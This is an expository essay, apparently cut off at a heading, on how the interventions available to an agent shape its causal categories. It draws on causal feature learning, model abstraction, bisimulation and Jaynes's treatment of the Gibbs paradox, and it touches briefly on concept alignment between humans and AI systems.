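# How an agent's possible interventions shape its causal categories: AI systems and humans compared

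## What a causal macro-variable is, and how it depends on possible interventions

A causal macro-variable is a large-scale quantity, such as the temperature of a gas, that groups many detailed states of a system together because they have the same effects. A complete description of a litre of gas would list the position and velocity of each of its roughly 10²² molecules. Engineers use temperature and pressure instead, because two arrangements of the molecules that share both push a piston equally hard. Inflation, rainfall and traffic group detailed states in the same way. Which groupings work depends partly on what someone can change. People act on the world with hands, tools, medicines and laws. Other groupings might be useful to a machine that could move single molecules or rewrite a million prices in a second.

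A system's *micro-state* is its complete description, such as the value of every pixel in an image or the state of every molecule in a gas. A *macro-variable* divides the possible micro-states into non-overlapping categories, and each of its values stands for one category of micro-states that count as equivalent. Such a division is called a *partition*. A micro-state constitutes the macro-variable's value rather than causing it. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) point out in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* that pixels constitute the features of an image, much as atoms constitute a table, and that nobody can change a feature without changing the pixels.

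Causes also differ from mere signs. A low barometer reading makes rain likely, but forcing the needle down does not change the chance of rain. In the usual notation for this difference, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(rain | needle low) is the probability of rain given that someone sees a low reading, and P(rain | do(needle low)) is the probability of rain after someone has forced the needle down. An *intervention* is an action that sets or shifts some part of a system from outside, and an agent's *intervention repertoire* is the set of interventions it can carry out. Human repertoires include turning a barometer needle but not lowering the air pressure over a whole county.

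Setting a macro-variable is less simple than setting a needle, because many micro-states share each of its values. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) discusses years of schooling as a cause of later income. Suppose a year of engineering classes adds 5 units of income and a year of drawing classes adds 1. One more year of schooling then adds 5 if the pupil studies engineering, 1 if the pupil studies drawing, and 3 if the pupil spends half the year on each. In general, raising the total by one unit changes the outcome by the sum of βⱼdⱼ over all components, where βⱼ is the effect of component j and dⱼ is the amount by which that component changes. The total does not determine the dⱼ, so, as Tsao and colleagues stress, any claim about the effect of an aggregate presupposes some account of how the intervention changes the components. Researchers usually leave that account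 unstated. A change to a macro-variable that someone can make in several ways, with different effects, is an *ambiguous manipulation*, a term that goes back to Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on which interventions are possible. A ministry that can only lengthen a fixed timetable, half engineering and half drawing, will get 3 every time, so it can treat "years of schooling" as a cause of income. If it can also change the timetable, it has to take the subjects into account.

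### The fundamental causal partition

One way to find good groupings is to start from an *effect of interest*, the outcome whose response to interventions matters, and work backwards. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, put two micro-states in the same category exactly when

P(effect | do(state 1)) = P(effect | do(state 2)),

that is, when forcing the system into either state leads to every possible outcome with the same probability. (They write "man" for the setting of a micro-state and keep "do" for macro-variables, but the idea is the same.) They call the resulting division the *fundamental causal partition*. It is the coarsest description that keeps all the information about what the cause does to the effect. Merge two of its categories and some prediction about an intervention goes wrong; divide one further and no prediction improves.

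Their 2014 paper illustrates the idea with black-and-white images. For each image, a program tosses one coin to decide whether to include a vertical bar and another to decide whether to include a horizontal bar. A viewer then sees the image and may or may not perform a certain behaviour. The behaviour is more likely when the image contains a horizontal bar. It is also more likely when the vertical-bar coin comes up heads, because that coin influences the viewer by some route outside the image. The two bars are therefore equally good predictors for someone who only watches. But painting a horizontal bar into an image makes the behaviour more likely, while painting in a vertical bar has no effect because it doesn't change the coin toss. The causal partition therefore has just two categories, images with a horizontal bar and images without one. It ignores where the bar sits and whatever else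 the pixels show.

The watcher would have sorted the images more finely, by both bars. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, except in cases that have probability zero, the causal partition results from merging categories of the observational partition, which groups images by what they predict. One experiment for each observational category is then enough to find the causal partition. They also trained a neural network to edit images to switch the behaviour on or off. Almost 40 per cent of the edits failed at first, and about 6 per cent failed after twenty rounds of testing edits and adding the results to the training data.

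A related method has recovered a category that people already had. El Niño is an irregular warming of the eastern equatorial Pacific, which the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration defines by sea temperatures more than 0.5°C above normal in one region. In *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) gave an algorithm 13,140 unlabelled maps of wind over the equatorial Pacific and as many of sea temperature, all overlapping weekly averages from 1979 to 2014, and had it sort each set into four categories. In one temperature category, about three quarters of the maps passed the 0.5°C threshold for El Niño. In another, about 85 per cent showed the opposite anomaly, La Niña. Ordinary clustering, which groups the temperature maps by similarity and ignores the wind, could not match this even with sixteen clusters.

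The category therefore seems to depend more on the relation between wind and water than on how the water looks. However, the data are observational, since nobody set the wind. Chalupka and colleagues also warn that sea temperature affects the wind in turn, a feedback loop their theorems do not cover. The study is good evidence that grouping states by what occurs with them can yield a human category, but not that people need to be able to act on the category to hold it. If anything, El Niño suggests the opposite, because humans formed the concept without any means of setting what it describes.

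A further difficulty is that the definition compares all micro-states, and so assumes that someone can set each of them. This is not a problem for images, because anyone with an editing program can produce any pattern of pixels. In other domains, according to the 2014 paper, physical constraints restrict interventions much more. No one can put a gas into a chosen arrangement of 10²² molecules, for example. One response is to count every conceivable intervention. The partition then depends only on the system and the chosen effect, so it is the same for all agents, whatever they can do. The alternative is to count only the interventions a given agent can perform, which makes the partition relative to that agent.

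### Macro-models and allowed interventions

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, define a causal model to include a set of allowed interventions. Their example is a room with a window and two light bulbs. The agent can remove the bulbs but cannot switch them on, because the switch is out of reach, and there are no curtains. The model therefore allows four interventions: doing nothing, removing the first bulb, removing the second, and removing both.

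Rubenstein and colleagues call a macro-model an *exact transformation* of a micro-model if two procedures give the same probabilities for every allowed intervention. The first is to perform the intervention on the micro-model and summarise the result in macro-terms. The second is to translate the intervention into macro-terms and perform it on the macro-model. The translation must also respect the order in which interventions build on one another. When these conditions hold, people can reason about heating a gas, for example, without considering its molecules. Whether a macro-model is exact depends on which interventions are allowed. Rubenstein and colleagues remark that the macro-models they prove exact would stop being exact if they allowed larger sets of interventions.

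Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, suggest that the list might contain the interventions "under our control", which is close to the notion of a repertoire. In one of their examples, an object near the ground has a mass m, a speed v and a height h. The macro-model keeps only the kinetic energy K = ½mv² and the potential energy P = 9.81mh. If an agent can act only by setting mass, speed and height all at once, each action fixes both energies, and the macro-model passes.

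Now add one more lever: changing the mass while leaving speed and height alone. Take a light object with m = 1, v = 1 and h = 1, and a heavy one with m = 2, v = 0.71 and h = 0.5. Both have K = 0.5 and P = 9.81 (rounding aside), so the macro-model treats them as the same. Set the mass of each to 4. The formerly light object now has K = 2 and P = 39.24, the formerly heavy one K = 1 and P = 19.62. The same action on the same macro-state has given two results, and the macro-model fails. The physics is what it was before; only the agent's reach has grown. (The categories in this example are of states that an agent acts upon, whereas the images above were states that an agent brings about. A repertoire bears on both.)

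In another example from Beckers and Halpern, a campaign can air two advertisements to sway 99 voters, who fall into three groups of 33 whose members respond alike. If the campaign can intervene only through the advertisements, a model that tracks each group's vote total is enough for its purposes. If it could also fix voter 3's vote, no intervention on the group totals would correspond to that change, because the total for voter 3's group would still depend on the other 32 members.

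A very short list of allowed interventions makes the test too easy to pass. Beckers and Halpern show that if the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, two unrelated models can each count as an exact transformation of the other. Many sets of categories will therefore serve an agent with few possible interventions equally well. Beckers and Halpern propose stricter definitions, some of which derive the allowed interventions from the grouping itself. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, report that there is still no consensus on which definition suits which situation.

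Some experimental evidence supports using interventions as the test. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) took ten simulated systems with agreed macro-level explanations, made deliberately broken versions of those explanations, and tried over thirty measures of whether an explanation holds. Only causal measures reliably distinguished the sound explanations from the broken ones, and only when they also included interventions on the micro-variables that the explanation leaves out.

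Even the direction of causation between macro-variables can depend on which interventions an agent can make. In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) consider four quantities, X₁, X₂, Y₁ and Y₂, where Y₁ copies X₁ and X₂ copies Y₂. The macro-variables are the average of the two X's and the average of the two Y's. An agent that can change only X₁ and Y₁ finds that raising X₁ by 2 raises both averages by 1, while raising Y₁ raises only the Y average, so it concludes that the X average drives the Y average. An agent that can change only X₂ and Y₂ finds the reverse. They infer that causal direction "is not a property of the system alone". This is right about the averages, but the example doesn't extend it to the four underlying quantities, because the two agents would agree about those if they pooled their results.

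Agents also differ in their goals. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) proposes merging values of a variable whenever doing so does not lower the highest expected utility the agent can get by intervening. Expected utility is the average worth of the outcomes to that agent. Two agents with the same possible interventions but different goals could then end up with different categories. So a difference in categories does not prove that the agents' possible interventions differ, and anyone who cites such a difference as evidence needs to check whether the agents' goals differed too.

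### Splitting and cutting across

Suppose four micro-states sit at the corners of a square, with a and b on top and c and d below. One agent sorts them by row, into {a, b} and {c, d}. If a second agent uses {a}, {b} and {c, d}, it has *split* (or refined) the rows, because every new category lies inside an old one. If it sorts by column instead, into {a, c} and {b, d}, its categories *cut across* the rows, because each column contains part of both rows. Similarly, sorting a library's books by author within each subject splits the subject categories, while sorting the same books by size cuts across them.

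When the agents try to communicate, one that has split the top row can recover it by merging a and b. An agent whose categories are columns cannot recover the rows by merging columns, so it has to go back to the micro-states or do without the rows. Both are cases of *ontological divergence*, in which two agents' categories differ in more than name, but the divergence is more serious when the categories cut across each other.

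This matters for artificial intelligence because people state what they value in human categories. They may ask a machine to injure no one, keep a promise or leave a forest standing, and "injure", "promise" and "forest" each cover countless micro-states. A system that groups those micro-states differently may not represent what the person asked for. Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that what a person values, and is even able to value, depends on that person's concepts. They show formally that a system which infers people's values from their behaviour but neglects their concepts can get those values systematically wrong. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, conclude that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can even attempt to align their values. How often the problem would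 arise is unsettled. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that a wide variety of minds will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. If it is true, the problem should be rare.

This raises two questions. Do humans share so many concepts because their similar bodies and tools give them similar abilities to intervene? And should an agent with a wider set of possible interventions be expected to form categories that differ from human ones?

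## Two agents with different levers on the same small system

A box contains two hidden bits, u and v. At the start of each round, one fair coin sets u to 0 or 1 and another sets v, so the box has four equally likely micro-states. The box has two levers, h and g. Pulling h yields 1 if u = 1 and -1 if u = 0. Pulling g yields 10 if v = 1 and -10 if v = 0. An agent may pull any number of its levers, including none, and an unpulled lever yields 0.

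| Micro-state | Lever h pays | Lever g pays |
|---|---|---|
| u = 1, v = 1 | +1 | +10 |
| u = 1, v = 0 | +1 | −10 |
| u = 0, v = 1 | −1 | +10 |
| u = 0, v = 0 | −1 | −10 |

The agent cannot see the bits, but an assistant can. The agent chooses a set of categories in advance, and before each round of pulling, the assistant announces which one the state belongs to.

An agent that has only lever h needs to know the value of u. It pulls the lever when u = 1, which wins it 1 in half of the rounds and 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.5 per round. An agent that has only lever g needs to know v instead, and averages 5. The two agents' categories cut across each other, because v is 1 in one of the states with u = 1 and 0 in the other. An agent with both levers averages 5.5, but it needs to distinguish all four states, so its categories subdivide those of both other agents.

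Suppose the agent with both levers can remember only two categories. Of the seven ways to divide the four states in two, sorting by v earns the most, at 5 a round. Setting any one state apart from the other three earns 2.75, sorting by u earns 0.5, and sorting by whether the two bits match earns nothing. The agent therefore keeps v and ignores u. If it started with only lever h, gaining g has led it to replace its old categories with ones that cut across them, although it can still do everything it could do before. This depends on the stakes, because if lever g won or lost only 0.5, the agent would do best to keep u, and its categories would not change.

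### Why a new lever splits categories

With unlimited memory, the wider repertoire only split categories. This holds for any system, as long as the micro-states and the effects of interest stay the same and the wider repertoire contains every intervention in the narrower one. An agent with the wider repertoire can put two states in one category only if each of its interventions has the same effects in both. Those interventions include all those in the narrower repertoire, so an agent with the narrower repertoire can also put the two states together. Each category of the agent with the wider repertoire therefore lies inside a single category of the other agent.

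The argument needs more care when actions also change the state, because two states may give the same reward now but lead to different futures. The usual model is a *Markov decision process*, in which the agent picks an action at each step, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The reward and the probabilities of moving to each state depend only on the current state and the action. A partition is *stable* if, for every action, any two states in the same category have the same reward and the same probability of moving into each category. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup describe the coarsest stable partition in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2004) under the name *stochastic bisimulation*, a concept that Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig developed for these processes in 2003.

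This definition refers to itself because whether two states belong together depends on the categories they lead to, and those categories may differ between the two agents. The proof avoids this problem in four steps.

1. Take the coarsest partition that is stable for the larger repertoire.
2. This partition is also stable for the smaller repertoire, which requires the same agreement for fewer actions.
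3. Every partition that is stable for the smaller repertoire is either the coarsest stable one or a finer version of it.
4. So the larger repertoire's partition equals the smaller repertoire's coarsest partition or splits it.

Step 3 holds because any two stable partitions can be combined by merging all categories that overlap, directly or through a chain of overlaps. Each merged category is a union of whole categories from each original partition. Two states that share a category in either original partition have equal chances of moving into each of that partition's categories, and therefore into each merged category. The same is true of states connected by a chain, because it is true of each link. The merged partition is therefore stable, and merging all the stable partitions gives a single coarsest one. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give an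 algorithm that finds it. The algorithm starts from the distinctions that matter for reward and splits any category whose members differ in where an action takes them, until no such category remains.

A standard test problem shows how a new action can split categories indirectly. In the version used by Guo and Leong (2010) in *An Analytic Characterization of Model Minimization in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, a robot fetches coffee and tries not to get wet. Its reward depends on whether the user has coffee and whether the robot is dry. It can travel between the office and the shop, buy coffee, deliver coffee and pick up an umbrella. If it couldn't travel, it would never get wet and could ignore the weather and the umbrella. Adding travel splits its categories by weather and umbrella, but only while the robot is dry, because in this problem a wet robot stays wet whatever happens.

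Guo and Leong also prove that, when rewards depend only on the state, the coarsest stable partition is a *product* of the partition by reward and one partition for each action. The product of several partitions is the coarsest partition that refines all of them. The box has the same structure, although its rewards depend on the lever as well as the state. Lever h contributes the division by u, lever g contributes the division by v, and their product separates all four states.

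### What cutting across requires

If one agent's categories cut across another's, some condition of the splitting result must have failed. The simplest possibility is that neither agent's repertoire contains the other's. This is true of the agent with only h and the agent with only g, even if they have the same memory and goals. It might also be true of a machine and people if the machine gained new abilities but lacked some that people have.

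The agents may also care about different effects. Suppose one agent has only lever h and a second has both h and v, but h yields tokens that the second agent has no use for. The second agent sorts by v. It can do everything the first agent can, and its memory is unlimited, yet its categories cut across the first agent's.

Limited capacity is the third possibility, and probably the most common in practice, because exact agreement is a very strict standard. Ferns and colleagues give the example of two states that lead to a rewarding state with probabilities p and q. Bisimulation separates these states if p and q differ at all, so they propose measuring how far apart two states are instead. For each action, they compute a weighted sum of the difference in reward and the difference in what is likely to come next. The distance is the largest of these sums.

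The distance between two states is a maximum over actions, so a new action can increase it but never reduce it. This is the splitting result in graded form. It also explains how a new action can produce categories that cut across the old ones. For the agent with only h, two states that differ in u are 2 apart (leaving out a constant factor), and two states that differ only in v are 0 apart. When the agent gains g, states that differ only in u are still 2 apart, but states that differ in v are now at least 20 apart. An agent limited to two groups will now put states that differ only in u together, although it used to separate them.

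Designers of planning systems make this trade deliberately. In *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, Dean et al. group states that behave almost alike and vary the permitted error, accepting worse solutions in return for fewer categories. The splitting result is not guaranteed to hold for these approximate groupings.

Categories can also cut across each other if an agent sorts states by which lever it should pull, whereas the proof sorts them by what each lever would do. Suppose that the agent with both levers may pull only one per round. When v = 1 it should pull g, whatever u is. When v = 0 it should pull h if u = 1 and do nothing if u = 0. It therefore needs three categories, and the first includes both states with u = 1 and states with u = 0. These categories cut across those of the agent with only h, even though the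 repertoires are nested, the payoffs are the same and memory is unlimited. Knowing u when v = 1 would not increase the agent's payoff. This is exactly the grouping that would result from the previous section's proposal to merge states whenever doing so does not lower an agent's expected utility.

### More states or more kinds of operation

An agent can gain a wider repertoire by reaching more states or by becoming able to do more kinds of things in the states it already reaches. Suppose a technician adds a third setting to the box, u = 2, at which lever h wins 3. An agent that meets this setting needs a new category, but it has no reason to change how it sorts the old states. Lever g adds no states, but it gives an agent reason to separate existing states that it had grouped together.

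The same goes for states that an agent brings about. In the fundamental causal partition, whether two micro-states belong together depends only on what follows from setting each of them, so being able to set a third doesn't affect this. A furnace that reaches higher temperatures extends the classification of heating's effects on a metal to those temperatures. A tool that magnetises the metal at temperatures people could already reach may change the existing classification. Some abilities do both. Travel, for example, takes the coffee robot to a new place and also makes the weather relevant in the old one.

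Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe an urn of red and blue balls, with more of each in reserve, although they use the example for another purpose. One agent can swap a red ball for a blue one or the reverse, and can add or remove red balls. Another agent can make the same swaps, but adds and removes blue balls instead. Given enough balls, both agents can produce any combination of red and blue, so they differ only in which changes they can make in a single step.

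According to Janzing and Garrido Mejia, this is enough to reverse the direction of causation. Their account, *phenomenological causality*, starts from a set of *elementary actions*. X causes Y if each elementary action either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X alone and changes the relation. For the first agent, a swap changes the number of blue balls but preserves the rule that red equals the total minus blue. Adding a red ball leaves the number of blue balls alone but changes the rule, because it changes the total, so blue causes red. For the second agent, red causes blue by the same reasoning.

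The two agents would make the same prediction about any sequence of additions and swaps, so they don't really disagree about the urn. The arrow reflects which changes take fewer steps. The first agent can change the number of red balls alone in one step, but needs two steps to change the number of blue balls alone, by adding a red ball and then swapping it. Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit that the example is artificial, but they defend the arrow because it stays consistent when the urn becomes part of a larger system with ordinary causes and effects. They leave open why some actions should count as elementary and others not.

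The available actions alone do not determine the causal direction either. In another of their examples, a keeper always has the same three actions: changing the number of rabbits in a hutch, changing the amount of food, and giving the rabbits an appetiser. When food is plentiful, adding rabbits raises total consumption but leaves consumption per rabbit unchanged, while the appetiser raises both, so consumption per rabbit is the cause of total consumption. When food is short, adding rabbits lowers consumption per rabbit but leaves the total unchanged, while extra food raises both, so total consumption is the cause of consumption per rabbit.

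### When an action counts as an intervention on a variable

In the previous section, two agents disagreed about whether the X average drives the Y average or the reverse. Their repertoires were not nested, since one could change only X₁ and Y₁ and the other only X₂ and Y₂. A third agent that can change all four quantities can raise the X average through X₁, which also raises the Y average, or through X₂, which does not. Raising the X average is therefore an ambiguous manipulation for this agent, and so is raising the Y average. The agent cannot say which average is the cause, so it has to drop the averages and work with their components, as we would expect from the splitting result.

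*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows how hard it is to defend a rule that only certain ways of raising an average count as intervening on it. Someone might invoke such a rule to object that the third agent was careless. In the paper's opening dialogue, Sofia believes that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar forces B to equal 5, A will vary just as it did before. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A now always equals 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and asks him to try again. Eventually he finds an action that leaves A unaffected, and she declares her prediction correct. But if Sofia accepts only actions that leave A unaffected, her prediction will come true whether A causes B or B causes A.

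Jørgensen and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They set out four reasonable requirements for deciding which actions count as which interventions:

- An action that produces the results of an intervention in the model counts as that intervention.
- One action does not count as two interventions that would have different results.
- Whether an action counts does not depend on which other interventions the model includes.
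- An action that creates new dependencies between the variables does not count as an intervention.

Together these requirements force the circular rule that Sofia used, at least for any action that changes something. Under that rule, every causal model that fits the passive observations passes every experiment. Anyone who wants experiments to be able to refute a causal model has to give up one of the requirements.

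One option is to count only the simplest action that brings about the change in question. Another example from Jørgensen and colleagues shows how much then depends on what "simplest" means. There are six positions, numbered 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. Odd positions give a reward of +1 and even ones −1. Someone who goes to a random position on the left has a two-thirds chance of winning, compared with one third on the right. If the simplest action is the least specific one, "go left" means going to a random position on the left, and the side counts as a cause of the reward. If the simplest action is the shortest walk, "go left" means going to position 2, the nearest one on that side. That position always loses, so the model that treats the side as a cause of the reward fails.

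The same example can be read in terms of what an agent can do. An agent that can choose only a side can treat the side as a cause, but one that can walk to any position has to take the positions into account, because position 1 always wins and position 2 always loses. Like Rubenstein and colleagues before them, Jørgensen and colleagues find that a model can fail when more actions become available, and they conclude that a system has no unique causal representation.

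An agent that gains new abilities does not always need a more detailed model. Suppose that an outcome equals X₁ + X₂ plus some noise, and that an agent can set either quantity or both. If an action that sets both also counts as an intervention on X₁ alone, a model that represents the two separately wrongly predicts that X₂ will keep varying. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a model containing only the total and the outcome still predicts correctly. A unit of X₁ has the same effect on the outcome as a unit of X₂, so it does not matter how a given total is divided between them. Being able to divide it in new ways therefore gives the agent no reason to model them separately.

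Scientists in an established field usually share an unspoken understanding of what counts as changing one thing and leaving the rest alone. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that this shared understanding is less likely when a language model proposes experiments and a person carries them out. The two may then agree on a causal model and still disagree about whether an experiment has refuted it.

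### Do causal facts depend on who can intervene?

So far in this section, the variables and arrows an agent uses have depended on its abilities. Many philosophers would object that causation has nothing to do with anyone's abilities. James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) is the best-known statement of *interventionism*, the view that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. For Woodward, an intervention is a change to X that affects Y only through X and is independent of Y's other causes, whether or not anyone could carry it out. The Moon causes the tides because the tides would be different if something moved the Moon, even though no one can move it.

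Peter Menzies and Huw Price take the opposite side in *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993). They hold that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They argue that being a cause has to do with how things appear to creatures that act, just as being red has to do with how things look to normal observers. On this *agency theory*, a being that watched the world but never acted in it would have no use for the concept of causation.

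The agency theory has obvious difficulty with causes that nobody can control. Friction between tectonic plates causes earthquakes, but no agent can bring about the friction. Menzies and Price answer that the situation resembles others that people can manipulate, such as the models that seismologists build. Woodward finds this unconvincing because a small model may behave quite differently from a continental plate, and whether it resembles the plate in the right way is itself a question about causes. This seems to me a serious weakness in the agency theory as an account of what causation is.

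The two sides disagree less about repertoires than they seem to. Menzies and Price speak of what *a* free agent could do, not what one particular agent can do, so even their theory does not give every agent its own causal facts. In the box, for example, the value of v determines what lever g yields whether or not any agent has lever g. An agent that has only lever h and ignores v lacks a category it has no use for, but it would be mistaken only if it claimed that v makes no difference to what any lever yields.

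In reply to Woodward's objection, this suggests that causal facts may be the same for everyone even though the choice of variables depends on the agent. Interventionism does not specify which variables to use, and considering every possible intervention does not help to choose them. By the splitting result, each further intervention leaves the categories as they are or makes them finer. If the box had a lever for every way of assigning payoffs to its states, the only categories left would be the four micro-states. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contains a parallel result about models of an environment. The more ways of behaving and of valuing outcomes a model has to get right, the fewer models qualify, and if it has to get all of them right, only a perfect model qualifies. Keeping categories coarse therefore usually requires leaving out some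 interventions, and the ones an agent cannot perform are natural candidates. Woodward's later work on choosing variables (2016) allows that a good choice depends partly on what the investigator wants to do.

The reply works best where everyone can agree on a detailed level of description at which it is clear what counts as an intervention. In the box, that level is the two bits. Jørgensen and colleagues note that in an artificial neural network, it is the activations of single neurons, which a researcher can set directly. They regard such cases as exceptions. Usually, deciding whether someone has intervened on a large-scale variable requires knowing what happened to smaller-scale ones, and the same question then arises about those. They add that Woodward's definition leads to a similar regress, a criticism they credit to the philosopher Michael Baumgartner.

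Janzing and Garrido Mejia contrast the Moon with a country's gross national product. Moving the Moon would be extremely expensive, but everyone knows what it would mean. Governments change the national product all the time, yet economists would struggle to agree on which policies intervene on it and which affect employment by some other route. Woodward can therefore say that the causal facts about the Moon do not depend on what anyone is able to do. But there may be no definite causal fact about the national product for agents to share until someone specifies the actions.

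## Two kinds of argon: entropy and what an experimenter can control

In the box with two levers, a new lever gave an agent a reason to separate states it had grouped together. Thermodynamics, the study of heat and work, has a much older example of this. It concerns entropy, a quantity physicists use to calculate how much work someone can get from a system.

Rudolf Clausius defined changes in entropy using *reversible* processes, which someone can run backwards without leaving a change anywhere else. To find the change between two states, we divide the heat absorbed at each step of a reversible process from one to the other by the absolute temperature at that step, then add up the results. When n moles of gas slowly push out a piston, expanding from volume V₁ to volume V while a large heat bath keeps the gas at temperature T, the gas does work nRT ln(V/V₁), where R is the gas constant (8.314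 joules per mole per kelvin), and absorbs the same amount of heat. Its entropy therefore rises by ΔS = nR ln(V/V₁). If the gas rushes into an empty space instead, it ends in the same state, so its entropy rises by the same amount, but it does no work, and the work lost is TΔS.

### The Gibbs paradox

Now suppose a partition divides a box between two different gases at the same temperature and pressure. Of the n moles in total, the first gas makes up a fraction f, so it also fills a fraction f of the volume. When someone removes the partition, each gas spreads through the whole box as if the other were not there. The entropy of the first rises by −nRf ln f and that of the second by −nR(1 − f) ln(1 − f). Together this gives the *entropy of mixing*:

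ΔS = −nR[f ln f + (1 − f) ln(1 − f)].

For equal amounts of the two gases, the entropy of mixing is nR ln 2. If both sides contain the same gas, it is zero, because putting the partition back restores the original state.

Josiah Willard Gibbs pointed out in the 1870s that the formula for the entropy of mixing depends only on the amounts of the gases, not on what they are. Mixing two almost identical gases produces the full entropy of mixing, but mixing two samples of the same gas produces none. This jump became known as the Gibbs paradox, a name that McGlynn (2025), in *Reminder of Jaynes’ views on two key issues of Gibbsian statistical mechanics*, traces to an 1894 paper by Otto Wiedeburg.

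In *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992), the physicist E. T. Jaynes argues that Gibbs had already explained the jump, which comes from a change in what people mean by "restoring" the gases to their original state. Restoring two different gases means returning the molecules of each to their own side, which takes work, whereas restoring two samples of one gas only means having the right amount on each side, whichever molecules they are.

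### Argon before and after Whifnium

Jaynes then imagines that argon is really two gases, A1 and A2, which are identical except that only A2 dissolves in Whifnium, a material that nobody will discover until the next century. Until then, no one can prepare pure A1 or pure A2. Even if a box happened to have pure A1 on one side and pure A2 on the other, no one could detect any change when they mixed. Scientists take the entropy of mixing argon with argon to be zero, and this correctly accounts for every thermodynamic measurement they can make.

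Once experimenters have Whifnium, they can deliberately fill one side with A1 and the other with A2. For one mole of argon, half of each kind, the entropy of mixing is now 8.314 × ln 2 = 5.76 joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, TΔS is about 1.73 kilojoules, enough to lift a 10-kilogram weight almost 18 metres.

To collect this work, an experimenter puts a movable Whifnium piston next to the partition and takes the partition out. A2 passes through the piston until its pressure is the same on both sides, so it then exerts no net force and does no work. A1 cannot pass, so it pushes the piston along. If the piston moves slowly enough for the heat bath to keep the temperature steady, A1 does about 0.86 kilojoules of work as it doubles its volume. A second piston, made of a material called Whafnium that lets A1 through and blocks A2, collects the other 0.86 kilojoules, which brings the total to TΔS.

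Selective barriers like this exist for some real gases. In *Homogeneity and Identity in Thermodynamics*, Wills cites textbooks that describe separating hydrogen from air with a palladium or platinum membrane.

### Why the second law seems to fail

According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a system and its surroundings does not fall. Jaynes has two observers watch two experiments. One observer knows about A1, A2 and the new materials, and the other does not. In the first experiment the gases simply mix, and in the second they mix by way of the two pistons. For the mole of argon above, the observers would calculate these changes in entropy, in joules per kelvin:

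| Experiment | Observer | Argon | Heat bath | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing without pistons | Uninformed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixing without pistons | Informed | +5.76 | 0 | +5.76 |
| Mixing with both pistons | Uninformed | 0 | −5.76 | −5.76 |
| Mixing with both pistons | Informed | +5.76 | −5.76 | 0 |

In the second experiment, the uninformed observer sees argon finish with the temperature, pressure and energy it started with, while 1.73 kilojoules of heat leave the bath and turn entirely into work. To this observer, that looks like a clear violation of the second law. The informed observer sees that the argon has gone from unmixed to mixed, and that its gain in entropy balances the bath's loss. Repeating the experiment yields no net work, because someone must first unmix the gases by pushing the pistons back, which takes 1.73 kilojoules.

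A third observer could trick both of them. Suppose A2 is two gases, A2a and A2b, which can be told apart only with another material, Whoofnium, and each fills half of the A2 compartment. If the third observer can control all three gases separately, they can get about 2.59 kilojoules from the mixing, more than the 1.73 kilojoules that the second observer was sure could not be exceeded.

Jaynes sees no end to this, because every system has more large-scale variables than anyone controls. He therefore states the second law more modestly, as the claim that no one can reproducibly lower entropy by manipulating only the variables that define the state. Someone who seems to have broken the law should look for a variable they left out.

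### A split that leaves the old categories valid

A thermodynamic state is a category containing every micro-state, or arrangement of the molecules, that fits the chosen large-scale variables. Its entropy measures how large the category is. Two experimenters who choose different variables can therefore assign different entropies to the same micro-state without either being wrong. As McGlynn recalls, Jaynes wrote in 1965 that one physical system corresponds to many thermodynamic systems.

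Tseng and Caticha (2001), in *Yet another resolution of the Gibbs paradox*, show how micro-states regroup when one kind of particle turns out to be two. When all the particles count as one kind, the micro-states that result from swapping them belong to a single group. For four particles, that group contains 4! = 24 micro-states. If two of the particles are of type a and two of type b, only swaps within a type stay inside a group, so the group of 24 splits into six groups of 2! × 2! = 4 micro-states each.

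The general result about nested repertoires predicts this split, because experimenters with Whifnium can still do everything they could before and are still interested in the same effect, the work they can get.

Jaynes stresses that even after the discovery, scientists can keep using the old variables (temperature, pressure, volume and the total amount of argon), take the entropy of mixing to be zero, and correctly predict every measurement that does not involve the new materials. But this works only if nobody else who handles the gas uses those materials either. In the second experiment, the old categories failed the uninformed observer because someone else used a Whifnium piston.

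According to Jaynes, the discovery of isotopes, atoms of one element with different masses, was "very nearly a realization" of his story. It left textbook writers confused about whether to include the entropy of mixing isotopes. The parallel is not exact, because a difference in mass also affects other properties, such as how fast a gas diffuses, whereas A1 and A2 differ only in how they respond to the new materials.

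Myrvold (2020), in *The Science of ΘΔᶜˢ*, quotes a related example from the physicist Nico van Kampen. When engineers tabulate the entropy of steam, they ignore that water is a mixture of ordinary and heavy water. Chemists can separate the two, but the difference does not matter to someone running a steam engine.

In another real case, the experimenter gains a new operation rather than a new material. In a spin-echo experiment, the magnetic spins of many atomic nuclei drift out of step until their order seems to have vanished. A suitable pulse then reverses the drift, and the order returns. The mathematician Harold Grad argued in 1961 that people with the equipment to do this should use a different entropy from people without it.

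### Is entropy subjective?

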